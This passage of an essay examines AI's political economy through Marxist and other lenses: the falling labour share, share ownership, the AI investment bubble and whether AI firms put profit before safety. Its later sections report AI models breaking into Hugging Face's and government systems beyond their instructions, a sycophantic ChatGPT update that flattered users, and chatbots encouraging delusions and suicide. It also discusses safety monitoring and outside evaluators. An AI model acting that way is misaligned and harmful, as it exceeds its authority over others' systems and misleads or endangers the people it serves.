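The labour share is the percentage of a country's output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Profits, rents and interest make up the rest, as Axios explains in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). In the United States, the labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that employees' pay was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits were a record share.

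AI cannot have caused most of the fall in the labour share, which began about two decades before ChatGPT. The share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By S&P Global's figures (2026), it averaged 61.7 per cent in the 1990s and 55.5 per cent from the start of 2020. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment. In his account, AI's effect so far has been to increase concentration.

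Profits by industry support his view. The economist Dean Baker, in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026), calculates that after-tax profits rose from 5.8 per cent of American output in 2000 to 12.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose by 303 per cent in computers and electronics, but they rose by almost as much in the chemical industry, which largely makes drugs, and by 590 per cent in fossil fuels.

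An older explanation connects the fall in labour's share of income to Marx's idea of centralisation without relying on his theory of value. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that the share fell mainly because sales moved to very profitable firms that spend relatively little on wages. The typical firm's labour share changed much less. If AI helps the largest firms most, it could continue this process even if no firm cuts pay.

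### Who owns the shares?

A falling labour share would matter less if workers owned the companies. Baker calculates that the rise in the profit share since 2000 is worth $2.1 trillion a year, or $15,400 per household. According to the Federal Reserve's household wealth accounts, the richest tenth of American households held almost nine-tenths of the shares that households owned directly or through mutual funds in 2025. The richest 1 per cent held about half, and the poorer half held about 1 per cent. If the $2.1 trillion went to households in those proportions, each household in the poorer half would get about $300 a year.

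These accounts list pension savings separately, so the $300 is too low. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker argued that pension funds had already made American workers owners of at least a quarter of the country's business, which he called "pension fund socialism". By 2022, 58 per cent of American families owned shares in some form. A nurse with a retirement account probably owns a little of Nvidia and Microsoft, and profits from their growth.

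Marxists can accept that a worker with a pension owns a small part of the AI companies and still object that she has no control over them. She usually doesn't choose the companies or vote the shares, and at Meta the votes would hardly matter, because Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of the shares but a majority of the votes. Pension funds do spread the gains from AI to much of the middle class, which makes a simple division between owners and workers less accurate than it was in Marx's time. They do much less for the poorer half of the population, because many low-paid workers have no retirement account.

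### Forecasts from outside Marxism

Some economists who reject Marx's theory also expect ownership to matter more. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise pay, because employers compete for workers only when an extra worker would add more output. An automated warehouse with one guard has very high output per worker, but hiring a second guard would add nothing. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu predicted that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour. He also predicted that it would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years, but he based that estimate on much weaker systems than today's.

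The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go much further in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate under capitalism. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to operate them. As machines became plentiful, labour became relatively scarce and wages rose, which partly offset the concentration of wealth. But they argue that if AI and robots can do all human work, adding capital will no longer make workers scarce, and nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of capital.

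Inequality among the owners of capital could keep growing. Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $100,000, and that after spending, the first family's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and the second's by 1 per cent. After 50 years they would have about $71 million and $164,000, and the first family would be more than 400 times as rich as the second, up from 100 times. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and to get better returns, partly because ordinary savers cannot easily buy into private companies. They propose a progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate.

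Like Zichen Song's model, they assume full automation, but they reach the opposite conclusion about profit because they don't assume that only human labour creates value. The result is at least as bad for workers. Marx thought accumulation would run into crises, but in their argument only politics could stop it. Their argument depends on machines replacing people almost everywhere. If customers still want human nurses and teachers, as Branko Milanovic expects, those workers become scarce and their wages can rise.

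Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks who gains most from AI depends largely on competition. In a November 2026 speech, covered by Reuters in *Fed's Barr* (2026), he described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity, as internet access did, and another in which a few companies and their investors take most of the gains. He said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. According to IANS's *US* (2026), he added that competition had kept access to AI relatively broad.

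### Cheap and free AI

Falling prices are the best evidence against the Marxist claim that the gains from AI go to owners. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In late 2025 about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and around one in twenty paid. Marx also expected competition to lower prices, but he thought owners would gain from this indirectly, through cheaper labour power, whereas users who get free legal or medical advice benefit themselves.

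In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the total benefit from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Roytburg describes something similar in the 1990s, when a handful of companies gained from software first, and productivity and then wages rose more widely as software got cheaper.

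If AI follows that pattern, owners may take most of the income from it while users get most of the benefit. Statistics on the labour share would miss the users' gain, because a free service adds little to anyone's measured income. But that gain doesn't replace a wage. A junior lawyer who loses her job can ask a chatbot for free advice on her lease, but she still has to pay the rent. The free service also gives her no say over the next model and no wealth to leave to her children.

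Free open-weight models threaten the profits of developers such as OpenAI more than those of the companies that sell chips and rent out data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that nearly matched the best American models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, since people who download a free model still have to run it on somebody's hardware.

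## Is the AI investment boom a sign of strength or of crisis?

DeepSeek's free model sent Nvidia's shares down by changing investors' expectations of the chip company's future profits. Nvidia still had the same engineers, chip designs and orders as the day before. Marx used the term "fictitious capital" for shares, bonds and other claims on future profits, and many Marxists think the AI boom depends on too much of it.

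Marxists who see the AI boom as a sign of crisis argue that it is a bubble, meaning that investors are paying more than future profits will justify. They also argue that money has poured into AI because profitability is falling elsewhere in the economy. Some add that the boom is a symptom of American decline. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

### A billion-dollar model

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model. Customers then pay $150 million a month to use it, and running it costs $50 million a month in computing, so the company recovers $100 million a month. If rivals need a year to match the model, the company gets back $1.2 billion, a return of 20 per cent. If they match it after six months and the price falls to the running cost, the company gets back only $600 million and loses $400 million, even though the model works as well as before.

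Marxists distinguish two ways such an investment can fail. The first is a failure of valorisation, the growth of capital in production, which in Marx's theory depends on workers adding more value than they are paid in wages. A model that takes many chips and very little labour therefore has a valorisation problem. The second is a failure of realisation, which means selling the product at a price that turns its value into money. The company that loses its lead after six months has a realisation problem, since customers paid $150 million a month only until they could get the same thing for less. Someone who rejects Marx's theory of value can still ask whether costs are too high for any price customers would accept, or whether competition keeps the price too low.

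Suppose five companies each spend $1 billion training a model, and together earn only $3 billion from customers after running costs. At least $2 billion of the $5 billion is lost. Marxists call this overaccumulation, meaning there is more capital than can earn the usual profit. It can happen even when every company acts sensibly, because one that held back would lose its customers to the other four. The losses can also restore profits, because whoever buys a bankrupt developer's data centre for a fifth of what it cost can make money at prices that ruined the developer.

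The company creates fictitious capital when it sells shares. If investors expect it to earn $200 million a year indefinitely and want a 10 per cent return, they will pay $2 billion for the whole company. The company has already spent the original $1 billion on chips, electricity and wages, and the $2 billion is only the price of a claim on future profits. If investors later expect $50 million a year, the company is worth $500 million, even if nothing in its data centre has changed.

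### Valuations and revenue

Timcke argues that AI developers have trouble with both valorisation and realisation. Competition pushes prices towards running costs, free open models limit what anyone can charge, and large customers negotiate discounts. He compares the result to the gluts Marx described, with spare computing capacity and trained models in place of unsold goods. He also notes that investors were relying heavily on distant profits in 2025, valuing OpenAI at $300 billion on annual revenue of $12 billion.

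In his figures for Anthropic, annual revenue grew ninefold, from $5 billion in 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026, which is hard to reconcile with his picture of fragile revenue. But the company's valuation grew faster still, from $61 billion to about $965 billion, rising from about 12 times revenue to about 20 times.

That rise in the multiple comes partly from mismatched dates. The $61 billion valuation is from a funding round in March 2025, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate did not reach $5 billion until August. In the next round, in September, investors valued the company at $183 billion, or about 37 times revenue. By that measure, they paid less per dollar of revenue in 2026 than in 2025. Twenty times revenue is still a high price. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue were profit, the company would need more than eighty years at that level to earn $965 billion, so investors must be expecting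 much more growth.

Timcke also suggested that models were approaching a plateau, citing the disappointed reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and forecasts that developers would run out of human-written text. Later progress has made this argument outdated. *Awaiting the Crash?*, published in New Left Review in July 2026, joked that not every customer needs an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. By November AI had helped to prove it. The joke's commercial point still stands, because a firm that wants its contracts summarised has no reason to pay extra for a model that can do advanced mathematics.

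The developers were still losing money in 2026. Michael Roberts, a British Marxist economist, wrote in June that OpenAI would use up about $17 billion of cash that year, and that Anthropic had used up $3 billion in 2025. *Don't Look Up*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is hostile to the industry, puts each company's losses at tens of billions of dollars a year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had found that the companies making models and applications were the least profitable in the AI industry.

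An AI company can run a loss even when its models are profitable. If it earns $1.2 billion from a model that cost $1 billion while spending $3 billion on the next, it loses $1.8 billion, although the first model returned 20 per cent. But each model costs more than the last, so if rivals match one too soon, the loss on it can wipe out the gains from all the earlier ones.

### How much revenue would be enough?

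According to *After AI*, an early 2026 essay on New Left Review's Sidecar blog, technology companies are on course to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. The essay cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10 per cent return. That equals about $35 a month from every iPhone user.

Judging by the essay's own figures, even this may be too low. Nearly three-quarters of the money goes on IT equipment, mostly chips that could be almost worthless after five years. Replacing about $3.7 trillion of equipment every five years would cost about $740 billion a year, before any profit. Roberts, whose figure is much higher than JP Morgan's, says the largest cloud companies would need $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year on top of their present total revenue of $1.5 trillion to earn a 10 per cent return.

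Revenue is growing very fast, though. Another ninefold rise would take Anthropic alone past $400 billion a year. But few companies keep growing at such a rate. Anthropic also pays much of its revenue to cloud companies for computing power, so adding its sales to theirs would count that money twice.

Developers could also charge more. *After AI* describes a strategy of keeping prices low while firms build AI into their work, then raising prices once leaving has become too expensive. In the billion-dollar example, the developer would have longer to earn its money back, because customers would stay even after rivals had matched the model. *Awaiting the Crash?* reports that developers have already moved business customers from flat fees to usage-based charges, and that Uber used up its annual AI budget in a single quarter. But companies including Amazon and Meta responded by limiting their employees'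 use of AI, and Chinese developers offer models that are nearly as good for much less.

Marxists who expect a crash disagree about what it would leave behind. Roberts thinks AI may eventually raise productivity and profits, but only after the bubble bursts, as happened with the railways and the internet. marxist.co.za (2025) similarly distinguishes pure speculation, which mostly moves money from late buyers to early sellers, from manias over a real economic development. *After AI* is gloomier, because railway tracks and fibre-optic cables outlasted the companies that laid them, whereas chips age quickly. But buildings and power connections last, and a trained model doesn't wear out, although a better one can make it obsolete.

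### Circular deals and borrowed money

Some of the industry's revenue comes from its own investors. Roberts imagines Microsoft spending $100 billion on hardware for data centres. Nvidia and other suppliers record the $100 billion as sales and invest it in OpenAI, which uses it to rent computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft's spending then comes back as revenue, although nobody outside these companies has bought anything. Actual deals have been less neatly circular, but *After AI* reports that Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major customer for its chips.

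Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which buys its chips, amounts to swapping chips for shares. It can pay off if OpenAI finds enough outside customers, but it makes demand look stronger than it is. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and its investment.

Rising valuations can also increase reported profits. When a company owns part of a private firm and new investors pay a higher price for that firm's shares, accounting rules can require the owner to record the increase as income. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia recorded $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal business in the first quarter of 2026, mostly from paper gains of this kind. This income raised the quarterly earnings of the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index by about 12 per cent. Investors who used those earnings to judge share prices were therefore relying partly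 on the prices of other shares.

Borrowing makes a bubble more dangerous. If shareholders paid for the billion-dollar model and it recovers $600 million, they lose $400 million and the damage largely stops there. If the company borrowed the money, it cannot repay its lenders, who may then be unable to pay their own debts. This is why *Awaiting the Crash?* treats credit as a greater danger than the stock market. It describes the Big Sky deal, in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone create a separate company to lease $35 billion of chips to Anthropic. The separate company does the borrowing, so the debt stays out of Anthropic's accounts. The chip supplier, Broadcom, guarantees $30 billion of it.

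The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

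The Bank also noted that AI investment had supported global growth. In one week in November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value and then recovered part of it, with only limited effects on other markets. The fall did not set off a financial crisis, but the Bank warned that a worse fall could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

Many people outside Marxism think there is a bubble. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as single-product companies competing with free models. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that several bubbles overlap, including overinvestment by companies and overpriced shares. It also says that generative AI has never offered products that enough people would pay for to make a profit. That claim is less convincing now that Anthropic's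 revenue has reached $47 billion. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, the economist Servaas Storm compares share prices with long-run earnings. American shares fell by 20 to 33 per cent after each of the last three peaks in that ratio.

AlgorithmWatch's *Maybe there is no AI bubble* suggests that the boom may differ from an ordinary bubble, partly because of its political backing. Governments could keep the money flowing even if consumers didn't pay for AI. In his Janata Weekly essay on the fetishism of AI, John Bellamy Foster similarly thinks the companies and their financiers expect Washington to rescue them after a crash, with a bailout larger than any before.

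The evidence for a bubble is strong but not conclusive. The amounts invested make sense only if revenue keeps growing at an exceptional rate for several more years, as it has so far.

### Does the boom come from falling profitability?

Timcke traces the boom back to the 1970s, when profitability in American manufacturing declined and capital began to move into finance. Finance's share of American corporate profits rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2006. He sees AI as the latest outlet for capital that cannot find good returns in ordinary production. He relies partly on Marx's argument that replacing workers with machines lowers the rate of profit, an argument that has serious problems. He notes that the leading developers had not published audited accounts and that his figures are consistent with his hypothesis but do not prove it.

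American investment has become lopsided. According to Roberts, spending on IT equipment grew by 11 per cent a year and on software by 8 per cent a year over the three years before his June article, while all other investment shrank by 1.6 per cent a year. Timcke's theory would explain this as investors moving capital away from poor returns elsewhere. It could equally mean that AI companies are outbidding everyone else for capital. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would discourage a factory owner from borrowing to expand. If the boom had begun because of a surplus of capital, interest rates should have been low.

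American profits don't fit the theory well either. Dean Baker calculates that they have more than doubled as a share of output since 2000. The rate of profit compares profits with capital, so it could still have fallen if capital had more than doubled relative to output, but capital has grown far less than that. Profits were low in 2000, which exaggerates the rise, but a more typical starting year would not show a fall. Roberts replies that the gains are narrow, and cites an estimate that Nvidia and the largest cloud companies accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent increase in profits outside finance. That is hard to reconcile with Baker's finding that drug and oil companies have also done very well.

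Foster's theory of monopoly capital, in which the giant firms' problem is too much profit rather than too little, fits these figures better. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025 and planned $650 billion for 2026. Twenty-one other large American companies, including Walmart and ExxonMobil, planned to spend a combined $180 billion. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026) also attributes the boom to monopoly-finance capitalism.

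But Foster understates how much the boom depends on actual profits. Roberts says the cloud companies paid for most of it out of their own profits until recently, and turned to outside money when their plans outgrew those profits. Foster also compares the $561 billion that five technology companies invested in AI from 2023 to 2025 with the $35 billion of income it brought in. This makes the shortfall look worse than it is, because much of the equipment they bought had only just started to earn money.

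A simpler explanation, illustrated by the billion-dollar example, is that five companies can overinvest because each is afraid of losing its customers, whether profits elsewhere in the economy are high or low. Competition alone can produce overaccumulation in AI, so a crash would not be evidence that profitability had already been falling.

### Does it show American decline?

Timcke takes this claim from the Italian economist Giovanni Arrighi, who described the history of capitalism as a series of cycles, each led by one dominant power. The leading country first expands production and trade. Later its industries face stronger competition and its capital moves into finance, a phase Arrighi called the autumn of that power's dominance. For example, as German and American industry caught up with Britain in the late nineteenth century, British capital shifted towards lending and overseas investment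 while London remained the world's financial centre.

The AI boom has some autumnal features, such as high valuations and heavy losses, but it is also an enormous construction project, which belongs to the first phase. Timcke acknowledges this mixture. The direction of investment is a further difficulty for his reading. British capital helped build railways in the United States, which later overtook Britain, whereas American investors are mostly funding data centres at home. American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than 23 times as much as Chinese companies.

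Private investment figures understate China's effort, because the state funds much of it. Timcke reports that Chinese cities issue vouchers covering 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of training a model, and that the government aims for AI to be used in 90 per cent of key economic sectors by 2030. *Awaiting the Crash?* compares capital spending, and its figures show the United States spending about eight times as much as China in 2025. If Chinese models come close to American ones at an eighth of the cost, some of the American spending looks like waste.

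Timcke thinks China is unlikely to take over in the medium term, because its low wages limit what its consumers can buy, its chip industry lags behind and the dollar remains dominant. Xi Jinping has also warned provincial officials against all rushing into AI at once, and Timcke thinks their rivalry could produce the same excess capacity and debt that it did in solar panels and electric cars. He expects a long period of instability with no clear leader.

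Rising powers also have financial bubbles. Foster compares the scale of AI investment with the American railway boom of the nineteenth century, which brought financial panics in 1873 and 1893. Many railway companies went bankrupt, but the United States was on its way to becoming the world's leading economy. It also kept its lead in computing after internet shares collapsed in 2000. An AI crash would therefore be as consistent with American strength as with Timcke's theory. Better evidence of decline would be American capital and engineers leaving for another country, or foreign customers switching to Chinese models and chips. Of these, a switch to Chinese models is the most likely because their prices are low.

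## Do AI companies put profit before the public interest?

Investors who have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI expect a return, and some measures to protect users, the public or the environment would reduce it. Marxists predict that companies will then put profit first unless the law or organised pressure stops them. Li (2026) argues in *Monthly Review* that competition makes restraint "tantamount to market exit", so no AI company can voluntarily limit its energy use without losing ground to rivals.

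Companies rarely publish what a safeguard costs or earns them, so the best evidence comes from lawsuits, regulators and the companies' own accounts of their decisions.

The law may be a weak limit on the pursuit of profit, because companies also influence the law. Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that measures such as the EU's AI Act put growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare, partly because of corporate lobbying. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accuses the companies of fighting regulation and then asking for help with the dangers they created. But AI companies don't all lobby for the same thing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants more regulation. Profit alone doesn't easily explain why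 two such similar companies disagree, although Anthropic might gain from rules that burden its rivals more.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and could not raise that much as a charity.

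In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Many were loyal to him, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The crisis had put that deal at risk.

A year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, was already suing OpenAI. Public Citizen again urged California's attorney general to investigate in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, citing Musk's claim that OpenAI no longer disclosed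 how it trained its models.

A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the change while Musk's case went on. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more effect. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the limit on investors' returns. It gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions.

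OpenAI is the best single case for the Marxist account, because the argument there doesn't depend on anyone being greedy. People who had set out to avoid the profit motive adopted it to buy chips. The final terms of the company's restructuring were better for the public than those it first proposed, because two state officials had the legal power to object.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot that agrees with its users can be more popular than one that is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed bad decisions. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

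The conflict was more direct later that year. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer for people in distress, and that its head of ChatGPT then told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users and set a target of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI had still released the safer model, which is evidence that it gave users' welfare some weight.

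The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, had already sued OpenAI when Florida did. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names both OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants. According to the radio station WIXY, the state alleges that they put speed to market and commercial gain above safety and disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

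Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the cases go far enough that OpenAI must hand over internal documents, those documents could show whether executives weighed safeguards against their effect on usage.

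The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters, are further along. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, lists her case and one from Texas, both against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Google had paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire the founders. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families.

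Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Public Citizen said in the title of its press release that the company had "belatedly" made the right decision. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued the company, weeks after federal regulators opened an inquiry and a day after two senators introduced a bill to ban such products for minors. The ban was also fairly cheap, since the company said under-18s were less than a tenth of its users.

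Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The age limit may have had little to do with it, because the company had also lost its founders, faced lawsuits and competed with free general-purpose chatbots. The bankruptcy may therefore not be an example of the "market exit" that Li says follows from restraint.

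The proposed sale of users' conversations is better evidence. People had confided in Character.AI's characters, and their conversations were among the assets left to sell for the creditors. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that user data would be included, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

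### The suit to stop frontier AI

In the widest legal challenge, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying more advanced models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists bioweapons and cyberattacks among the dangers. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and that the groups have had to divert resources from other work, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

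Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court.

In their case against the companies, the plaintiffs quote the companies' own warnings about AI. As examples of such warnings, Swenson notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

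These statements show that the leaders knew of the danger, but not why they carried on. Anthropic's founders have long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful developers to be at the front. A Marxist could reply that any company can make this argument, so it leads all of them to continue, just as competition would. But a leader who continues only because others will can be expected to welcome a regulation that stops everybody, and one who continues for the money to resist it.

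The leaders have a mixed record on that test. Altman has joined calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hopes the industry will slow down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves the exact thresholds open, and OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Li makes a very similar claim but infers from it that voluntary restraint is impossible, whereas OpenAI infers that companies need common rules.

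### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice held back unilaterally. In July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone instructing them to. Early tests also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

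OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

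OpenAI wrote that the August measures had "incurred great cost and delays", but gave no dollar figure. The billion-dollar model, which recovered $100 million a month and made a profit of $200 million in a year, gives a rough idea of the cost. If the company releases it two weeks late and rivals don't wait, it loses about $50 million, a quarter of the profit. If every company waits two weeks, it loses almost nothing, because the rivals' versions are late too. Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating such a pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

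Permanent monitoring could cost more than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that watching its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. At that rate, the company in the example, which spends $50 million a month running its model, would pay an extra $120 million over the year, more than half its profit.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. A company whose software breaks into other businesses can expect lawsuits and nervous customers. Siddiqui reports that employees had resigned and former researchers had warned the public. AI researchers are scarce, so their objections carry more weight than those of Kenyan content moderators. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, so pausing a training run would have been less of a sacrifice. The September delay became public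 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings, and that a serious accident before then would be especially expensive.

Fear of regulation is harder to distinguish from caution. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. No law seems to have required the pauses, but a company can exceed today's rules to avoid stricter ones.

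Even so, the pauses are evidence against Li. OpenAI stopped while its closest rival, Anthropic, kept going, having argued that its own safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI stopped again a month later and remained one of the leading developers, so restraint didn't mean leaving the market, at least for a few weeks. The case is evidence that competition leaves room for caution, but not that OpenAI gave up long-term profit, because a profit-seeking company might also have paused to protect itself.

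### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic chose a different form of restraint. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access like that of its own employees. METR may publish what it finds. The team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

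Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It drew on work that had begun in August, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

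A company could give that reason to protect its trade secrets or because it thought faster progress elsewhere was dangerous. Anthropic's announcement mentions both concerns, describing some information as useful to malicious actors and some as commercially sensitive. The assessment still has some value despite the redactions, because METR was free to disclose them and to describe what kind of evidence was missing.

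The arrangement has cost Anthropic little money so far. METR took no payment, and its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The greater risk to Anthropic is a damaging report, and because METR can publish one, the commitment is more than symbolic.

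SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is much of a check on the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few people, shares a research centre with staff of AI companies and has only such authority as Anthropic can take back. The last objection is the strongest. A bank cannot remove its supervisors after an unfavourable report, because the law put them there. Anthropic could end METR's access, although doing so just after a critical report would be embarrassing. METR's access is therefore protected by Anthropic's concern for its reputation rather than by law, and that protection will weaken if the public stops paying attention.

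### Electricity, water and carbon

A company's concern for its reputation protects its customers better than it protects people who live near a data centre and never use the product. Marxists think their prediction that companies put profit before the public interest should hold most clearly for environmental damage, because the people harmed often can't respond by switching to a competitor.

John Bellamy Foster has developed this argument for more than twenty-five years, and *Marxian Ecology and the Critique of AI Capital* (2026) takes up AI's effects on the planet. He starts from a passage in which Marx complained that capitalist farming robbed the soil. Food carried nutrients from the countryside to the cities, where they ended up as sewage instead of returning to the fields. Foster calls such a break in a natural cycle a metabolic rift. Li applies the idea to AI, which takes in fuel,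 fresh water and minerals and returns heat, carbon dioxide and electronic waste, while the companies' accounts record only the revenue.

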